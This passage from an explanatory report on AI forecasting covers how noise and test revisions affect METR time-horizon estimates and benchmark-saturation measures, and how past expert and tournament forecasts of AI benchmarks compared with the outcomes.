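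| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 131 days either way |
| Another success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 81 days later |
| Private tasks only (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 97 days later |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 30% shorter (0% to 60%) | 67 days later (0 to 173) |
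| Human times capped at eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter | 20 to 31 days later |
| Correction of a fitting mistake | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 42 days later |

METR made the last correction in early March, after finding that a term in its fitting program had made the success curves too shallow. A shallow curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, which can make a strong model's 50% horizon too long.

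Failures on very easy tasks have the same effect. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model.

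The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on guesses. The longest times in a noisy set are usually overestimates, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. It warns that this method is very uncertain. When METR applied the method to private tasks only, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the bottom of the model's published interval.

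Most of these corrections shorten the newest models' horizons more than those of older models, so they can also change the slope. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.2 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 35% shorter and 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time would be 3.9 months. For a threshold five doublings away, the slower pace alone would move the forecast date 3.5 months later.

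ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis tested how the human completion times affect the whole trend. METR's method treats each of these times as exact. Carrying their uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would roughly cancel METR's estimated correction for noise. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

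A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by 4.3 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. That shift is the same for every threshold, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. A 10% error adds three weeks to the seven-month wait for the working-month threshold and two months to the wait for the working-year threshold. A threshold would have to be 12 doublings away for the same error to add 4.3 months.

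Even the 4.3-month shift disappears if the question resolves on METR's own estimates and the error affects all tasks equally. If every human completion time is too long by a factor of 2.3, both today's published horizon and the future one that will settle the question are too long by that factor. The shift still matters to someone who wants to know when AI systems will actually complete a month of work.

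An error that varies with task length would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. METR also worries that a consistent error in its time estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of its longer tasks had only estimated times.

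The noise also makes it hard to tell what shape the trend has. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

### When do benchmarks stop separating the best models?

Noise matters most when the best models have nearly the same score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because a new kind of model may raise scores again.

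Their index compares the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. It measures only how close together the scores are, so a high value can result from either saturation or stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

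That count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 77%. The index is then 0.90, but with the actual number of items it would be 0.09. When they switched to the actual numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which tests saturate than about how many do.

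In a regression that included all the factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of items predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more items were less saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because more items reduce the standard error and therefore the index. The effect of age is modest in the raw data, where the saturated share rises from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, a difference that is not statistically significant.

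Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and tests that used templates did not differ significantly from those that didn't. Keeping test items private did not seem to help either, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

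Forecasters need to distinguish saturation from stagnation, because only saturation means the curve is near its ceiling. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the test was causing the remaining failures. A curve fitted then could easily have levelled off in the 80s, but by 7 April the top score had risen another 13 points.

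## What happens to a forecast when the test is revised?

When a test becomes too easy for the best models, or users find faults in it, its owners usually repair, extend or replace it. The revision can make a threshold such as 40 hours or 90% easier or harder to reach, which moves the forecast date even though no AI system has changed.

Test owners sometimes announce revisions in advance. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR explained that frontier models could already complete many of the tasks it used to measure time horizons, so it was building longer tasks and improving the existing ones. Anyone who made a time-horizon forecast that winter could expect the tasks to change before the forecast resolved.

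### From TH1 to TH1.1

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced its first set of tasks, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Of the 53 tasks it updated, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model earn credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

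METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The table gives the 50% time horizons, in minutes, for seven of the 14.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
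| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new values are inside the old 95% intervals, and the value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just below its interval. But the values for older models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is an increase from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

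The new software explains little of this. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes with Vivaria to 270 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly worse with Inspect. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random noise between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore follow a slightly different trend. ErnestScribbler kept METR's tasks and varied only the treatment of human times, which always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas the change of tasks shortened it by 21%.

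The revision also changed the dates of past crossings. On TH1, the first model with a horizon above three hours was Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On TH1.1, GPT-5 had already passed three hours in August. A forecast of a crossing by the end of September was therefore wrong on TH1 but right on TH1.1.

### When would a model reach 40 hours?

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and wants the date of a 40-hour (2,400-minute) horizon. With the doubling times since 2023, the two versions give:

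- TH1: log2(2,400/289) = 3.05 doublings, which take 505 days, until mid-April 2027.
- TH1.1: log2(2,400/320) = 2.91 doublings, which take 380 days, until 9 December 2026.

The revision moves the forecast date four months earlier. The higher starting value accounts for about 24 days of that and the shorter doubling time for the other 100.

The choice of period matters even more. The next table repeats the calculation with METR's other doubling times.

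| Trend fitted to models since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| 2023 | April 2027 | December 2026 |
| 2024 | October 2026 | August 2026 |

The revision hardly affects the dates in the first row, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both trends.

In its November 2026 update, METR put the horizon of recent models at about one working week. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra as one of these models, and Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) dates its release to 3 September. Going by that date, the crossing came at least three months before the TH1.1 forecast based on models since 2023, and seven months before the corresponding TH1 forecast. The two forecasts based on models since 2024 were off by less than two months, one too early and the other too late.

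This comparison is only approximate, since METR measured Astra's horizon of "about a working week" on a third set of tasks, TH2. That figure is also imprecise. If the horizon was really 30 hours, the crossing would come about six weeks later at the current pace, which is still well before December.

Forecasters can easily attribute a change in the doubling time to a revised test when it comes from measuring a different period. After the January release, *METR Time Horizons* reported that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about three and a half, and took this as a sign that human-level AI could be about three years away. But the seven-month figure covered 2019 to 2025, while the new one covered only recent models. For models since 2024, TH1 already gave a doubling time of 109 days, which TH1.1 shortened to 89.

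### How version links work

A version link is a formula that converts old scores to the new scale. To fit one, a researcher needs systems that took both versions. Costa uses the form

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + ε

Here g is the scale on which the researcher compares the scores, such as the logarithm for time horizons or the logit for percentages. α is a constant shift, β is the slope, and ε is the part of a system's new score that the other terms don't explain.

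If β is 1, the versions differ by a constant shift. Every time horizon then changes by the same factor, so the trend line moves up or down but the doubling time stays the same. If β is greater than 1, the new version stretches the gaps between systems, and the new doubling time is the old one divided by β.

METR's revision changed the models' horizons by very different proportions, so a constant shift describes it badly. The seven horizons in the table became 4% shorter on average (geometric mean). Shortening each old value by 4% would give GPT-5 a horizon of 133 minutes, but METR measured 214 after the revision. It would give the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 8.2 minutes, but METR measured 3.6.

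Costa, whose audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026, fitted a link to seven systems and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported. (The January figures in the table give a slope of 1.26, well inside Costa's interval.)

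Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests one reason why old models' horizons moved so far. They found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a small change in a model's measured ability can move its horizon a long way within that range. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons in that range. Nguyen and Fithian advise readers to check how human time relates to difficulty whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

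A link can also convert the threshold from one version of the test to the other. If the link is a line with Costa's slope through the average of the seven pairs in the table, 40 hours on TH1 corresponds to about 85 hours on TH1.1. The TH1.1 trend reaches 85 hours around 1 May 2027, two and a half weeks after the TH1 trend reaches 40. The two versions therefore give nearly the same date for a given level of ability. Their dates for 40 hours differ because 40 hours represents a lower level of ability on TH1.1 than on TH1.

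This conversion is very uncertain, because the longest horizon in the table is about five hours. Across Costa's interval for the slope, 40 hours on TH1 could correspond to anything from 42 to 174 hours on TH1.1. That range covers two doublings, or about nine months. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, but random error in them usually makes the estimated slope too shallow.

### How many shared systems does a link need?

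Seven systems are too few to detect moderate stretching. Costa calculated that the METR link has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference equally reliably would take about 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. For a threshold four doublings away, a slope of 1.1 instead of 1 moves the date by about seven weeks. Costa notes that choosing systems from across the old score range can change the required number a good deal.

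Costa's second link compares MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different questions and answer options. Six systems had taken both, and the slope depended heavily on the scale:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 (95% interval 0.793 to 1.159) |
| Probit (similar to the logit, but based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

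Whether a constant shift between the old and new tests is enough depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, and a better model scores 90% and 77%. On the logit scale, both gaps between the models are about 0.8, so the slope is close to 1 and a constant shift fits well. In percentage points, the gap is 10 on the old test and 17 on the new one, which gives a slope of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is about 2.1. The logit and probit are natural choices for scores between 0% and 100%, but Costa warns that this alone does not make either correct.

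The logit result is also weak evidence that the slope is 1. If the true slope were 0.976, a comparison of six systems would have only a 6% chance of detecting the difference, and reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 systems. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of the method because the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

The audit found a broader weakness in the evidence behind AI forecasts. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's TH1.1. By the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of the sources' shares, the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. When METR revises its tasks or human times, most of this evidence changes at once, and agreement among the 52 results does not amount to 52 separate confirmations. These figures describe Costa's selection of 62 systems, not the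 whole field. Costa doesn't blame METR for the concentration and credits its careful documentation with making the analysis possible.

Forecasts based on training compute have even less data behind them, because only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

### Indices and exams that changed during open forecasts

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's model an ECI of 166, the highest of any model at the time. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave the same model 169. Epoch AI may have re-estimated the index, added new results for Astra, or both. Either way, a threshold of 168 went from uncrossed to crossed without a new model. At 14 points a year, the 3-point difference equals about 11 weeks of growth in the index.

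The revision also affects whether Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 looks unusually early. If the newer figures raised Fable 5.2's score as much as Astra's, it would have scored about 171 on the earlier ones. That is 3 points above Epoch AI's September trend line, instead of 6, and inside the 90% interval. This makes a sudden acceleration look less likely, though the calculation assumes that Lee's figure and the September line come from similar versions of the index.

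A link, meaning a formula that converts old scores to new ones, cannot correct for every revision. Le Recul describes an independent index on which Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. In the current version, both score 53. Apart from rounding, no formula that always gives the higher old score a higher new score could produce this tie. On the old version, a forecast that Anthropic would have the top model and a forecast that some model would reach 60 both resolve "yes". On the new version, the first depends on the rule for ties, and neither of these models reaches the 60 needed for the second.

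A test can still settle a forecast after a company stops using it. Six weeks after OpenAI switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic reported a score above 90% on the old test. Cancelling the forecast question when OpenAI switched would have missed this crossing, while moving it to SWE-Bench Pro would have tied it to a test that OpenAI later stopped recommending too.

Humanity's Last Exam now has a shorter version, HLE-Diamond. Good Judgment Open's question about the exam is tied to a specific column on a particular dashboard, so a high score on HLE-Diamond will not count. But testers and companies may publish fewer scores on the full exam, which could make a crossing appear later than it happened. Forecasters also need to distinguish between the numbered versions of the ARC-AGI reasoning test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which can't settle a question about ARC-AGI-1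 or ARC-AGI-2.

### Writing a rule that survives a revision

Naming the version is the obvious protection, but it can leave a question with no usable score. The 40-hour target shows the problem.

| Rule | Situation in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| TH1 only | METR has no TH1 values for models released after November 2025 |
| TH1.1 only | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |
| Latest METR version | TH2 puts the frontier at about 40 hours |
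| 40 hours on TH1, converted to the latest version | Needs a link from TH1 to TH2 |

If a forecast can be resolved using the latest version of the test, it will usually get an answer, but forecasters then have to predict METR's choice of tasks as well as AI progress. A later version may even measure something else. Cotra doubts that the time one person needs will remain a good measure of difficulty for very long projects, because people can usually split a month of work into smaller pieces. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need, but a target of 167 working hours has no direct equivalent on that scale.

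Conversion between versions requires anchor systems, which are models that testers run on both. Companies can withdraw access to their models, as METR found when it prepared TH1.1. Models with downloadable weights are safer anchors because anyone with a copy can still run them years later. Costa recommends regularly retesting a fixed group of them. METR added several open-weight models to its chart in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but none of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample has a time horizon on TH1.1.

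The rule must also cover cases where the owner withdraws the test or deletes the target, as OpenAI did with the persuasion category in its safety policy. How the rule treats these cases can change the correct probability considerably. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and models would reach the threshold by the deadline in 60 of them if the test stayed available. In 30 of the 100, the owner withdraws the test before any crossing, usually because scores are already high. Those 30 include 25 of the 60.

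- If a successor test settles the question correctly, the chance of "yes" is 60%.
- If withdrawal cancels the question, 35 of the remaining 70 futures end in a crossing, so the chance is 50%.
- If withdrawal counts as "no", the chance is 35%.

Cancelling a forecast when its test is revised introduces a bias, because it mostly excludes futures in which AI progressed quickly. Someone who averages forecasts made under this rule without correcting for the bias will underestimate how fast AI progresses.

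A rule for the 40-hour target, written in early 2026, might have read as follows:

- The question uses METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1, and a model's release date counts as the crossing date.
- The first value that METR publishes for a model counts, even if METR later revises it.
- If METR stops using TH1.1 or calls values near 40 hours unreliable, its next version counts. The question's author converts the threshold with a link fitted to every model tested on both versions.
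- If fewer than ten models took both versions, the threshold stays at 40 hours on the new version.
- If METR withdraws the measure without a successor, three named judges decide by majority whether a model has met the target.

The minimum of ten is a compromise. Costa's figures suggest that about 30 would be better, but METR re-estimated only 14 models for TH1.1.

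## How did forecasts made several years ahead turn out?

Forecasts made several years ahead have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. The record covers only ten years and a handful of forecasting projects. Forecasts on some other topics overestimated the pace of change.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

The 32 milestones mentioned earlier come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), run by Katja Grace and colleagues, and range from folding laundry to winning at poker. The 352 machine-learning researchers who responded, about one in five of those contacted, estimated when the milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year, whether or not it chose to try.

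*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked which of the survey's 32 milestones AI systems had met by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore counted 10, and the experts' probabilities implied about 9. Levermore used their forecasts for five and a half years ahead because a lab may need a year to build something after it becomes feasible.

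To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three levels in the survey, and raised anything below 10% to 10%.

| Rounded probability | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The score is 0.21, and about 70% of it comes from the six milestones in the top row that AI systems met. Interpolating the forecasts for all 32 milestones instead of rounding them gives almost the same score, 0.22, though the rounding seems to exaggerate the error on some of the six. For example, the experts gave writing good Python code a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, which interpolates to about 24% after five and a half years.

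A score of 0.21 is modest, since giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI systems met, would have scored equally well. Levermore also tested altered forecasts. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened it to 0.31. The experts therefore had the overall pace about right and knew something about which tasks would come first, but they were too sure that certain tasks would take longer, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

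The grading is open to dispute. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers objected. Levermore changed the milestone for StarCraft, a strategy game in which an AI system had beaten most professionals but not clearly the best player, to "not met". This left the score the same because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty either way. Levermore also decided that ChatGPT could explain the moves in a computer game, which raised the score to 0.21.

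Another contested milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore counted it as not met, and a history teacher gave one ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9. Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk, counted it as met in 2023, the year of the experts' median forecast. Counting it as met would raise Levermore's score to about 0.24. By Alexander's grading, the experts' median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six.

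That balance has not lasted in mathematics. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a US university mathematics competition, by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, 8 of them within the exam time. Even counting only those eight, AI seriously challenged the top competitors long before the median expert expected.

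The median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, about 40 years too late. By May 2026 five leading journals had accepted papers built on proofs from Axiom's system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Researchers had supplied the problems and written the articles, so a grader who requires the system to choose its own theorems might not count this as the crossing. There is now little doubt that the theorems are difficult enough. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet that AI would not write a paper fit for a prestigious journal. The bet grew out of an online discussion in March 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 problems, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians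 to find many new uses for its ideas once they understand them.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score AI systems would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still classify images altered to fool it.

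| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance on each side, so for each benchmark, MATH and MMLU, the forecasters had given less than about a 5% chance to a score as high as the real one.

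The record on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, when Google published results for Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The timing matters less for the later forecasts. The Hypermind crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the record passed 50% three years earlier than forecast.

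Samotsvety, a higher-paid group of forecasters with a strong record, did no better. Steinhardt paid it about $2,500, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but Samotsvety had no such limit, which weakens that explanation for the crowd's error. In 2021 Steinhardt himself was surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% by 2025, and he said that 80% by 2028 would fit the crowd's trend but seemed wild to him. A version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% in August 2023. That result did not count because the resolution rule barred calculators, but the best eligible score had already reached 69.6% that June.

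Just after Minerva, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made forecasts for June 2023 that were much closer on both MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU.

### A second survey and a tournament in 2022

In summer 2022 Grace put the 2016 questions to a new panel of 740 researchers, only about 6% of whom had answered in 2016. The new panel did far worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones were met before the panel's median dates and none after. For eight of the nine, the panel had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Some had already been met before the survey. The panel's median date for winning at poker was 2027, but an AI system had done it in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had placed four to ten years away.

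That year the Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other to change them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The last row refers to July 2025, when AI systems first performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

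| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. One reason for the gap is that the superforecasters did not account for Minerva in their first MATH forecasts. They gave a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, although the record was already 50.3% when they made the forecast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI.

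### A virology test in 2025

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that threshold.

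In the survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best team after 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. It adds that models had probably reached another of the survey's 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats. Most respondents had expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040.

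The respondents were wrong about the present as well as the future. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, would already have beaten the median expert virologist on the test. SecureBio, which tested the models, did not publish the results until April 2025, so respondents could not look up the current score.

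### Why were the benchmark forecasts too low?

One possible explanation for the errors is that people start from what systems can do today and adjust too little. Alexander found a related habit in the two surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median date for a milestone moved three years. It would not have moved if researchers had held a steady view of when each milestone would arrive, and it would have moved six years if they had always placed each task the same distance away. Calling moderately hard tasks five to ten years away did little harm in 2016, but it failed in 2022, when several of those tasks were months away or already done.

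Anchoring also fits the improvement after Minerva, when Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted MATH far better from a starting point of 50.3% than they had from 6.9%. Anchoring fits the virology forecasts less well, because the respondents did not know the current score. They had an outdated picture of what models could do, which a perfect estimate of the growth rate would not have corrected.

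Forecasters may also have missed the steep middle of the S-curve by extending slow early growth in a straight line. We can check this with the Hypermind forecasts for MATH, since a logistic S-curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Logit of forecast | Actual score | Logit of actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | (starting score) | −2.6 | 6.9% | −2.6 |
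| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.9 | 50.3% | 0.0 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.8 | | |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.1 | | |

The forecast rises by 0.5 to 0.9 logits at each step, so the crowd expected gains in percentage points to speed up, roughly as they would on a logistic curve. The actual score rose by 2.6 logits in the first ten months, about four times the forecast, and then by 0.8 in the following year, close to the forecast pace. The error on this benchmark therefore came mostly from the first ten months.

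The jump came from new methods. The MATH scores available in 2021 were essentially those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. Minerva was trained on a lot of mathematical text, wrote step-by-step solutions, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A trend fitted to the earlier models could not have included these gains. The tournament's Olympiad forecasts had the same problem, since they came two years before the first reasoning models. Steinhardt's lesson from his later forecasts for 2023 was that he had expected only some of the possible improvements he listed for MATH to work, when most did, and that he had left out the effect of training larger models on more data.

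New methods explain well why forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad were too low. In virology and much of the 2022 survey, the errors arose because forecasters misjudged what AI could already do. These explanations don't establish whether forecasters underestimate AI in general, because the results also depend on which questions were chosen. People tend to ask about a benchmark while scores are still low and have much more room to rise than to fall. Companies then compete on the best-known tests. If analysts mainly revisit questions with surprising answers, the published errors will also look more one-sided than forecast errors were overall.

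### Forecasts that erred in the other direction

In Steinhardt's set, the adversarial CIFAR-10 score came in almost four points below the forecast, while the other three scores came in above theirs. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness rather than ability on ordinary tasks, and AI companies had less reason to compete on it than on MATH or MMLU. In the 2016 survey, experts were about 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, but nobody had shown this by early 2023. Levermore thinks no major lab had seriously tried.

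The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto found no bias in either direction across the 69 questions combined. This is evidence that forecasters are not generally reluctant to expect rapid change in AI, but some of the measures other than benchmarks are weak indicators of AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

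In the 2022 tournament, the same people who were too cautious about AI benchmarks were far too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but the no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH.

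High test scores can also lead forecasters to expect too much practical help from AI. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. In the group with internet access alone, 6.6% succeeded, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The virologists' median forecast of 40% was further off than the superforecasters' 16%. Because the trial was already under way, these forecasts are weak evidence about how well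 people predict multi-year trends. They do show that people who expect AI to cross a test threshold later than it does may still overestimate how much an AI that crosses it would help in a laboratory.

### How many independent cases are there?

The tournament forecasters' misses on four AI outcomes may reflect a single error, because one common cause, such as unexpectedly good language models, could lie behind all four. The chance of all four happening could then be as high as that of the least likely outcome alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. An 8.6% event is surprising, but forecasters should expect one occasionally. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, and either figure would suggest that the forecasters had badly misunderstood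 AI.

These results are probably only partly independent of one another, since MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models and the Olympiad is another test of mathematics. MATH and MMLU also appear in both the Hypermind forecasts and the tournament, some people took part in both, and at least one tournament forecaster cited Steinhardt's results as a warning. In the 2022 survey, ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine early milestones.

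Perhaps three episodes caused all the misses: the rapid improvement of language models in 2022 and 2023, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the unnoticed progress in virology. Prieto's analysis of benchmark questions adds some older evidence in the same direction, though most of its forecasts looked no more than about two years ahead. The tournament's next group of questions, which includes several on AI, will resolve in 2030.

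## How did forecasts made about a year ahead turn out?

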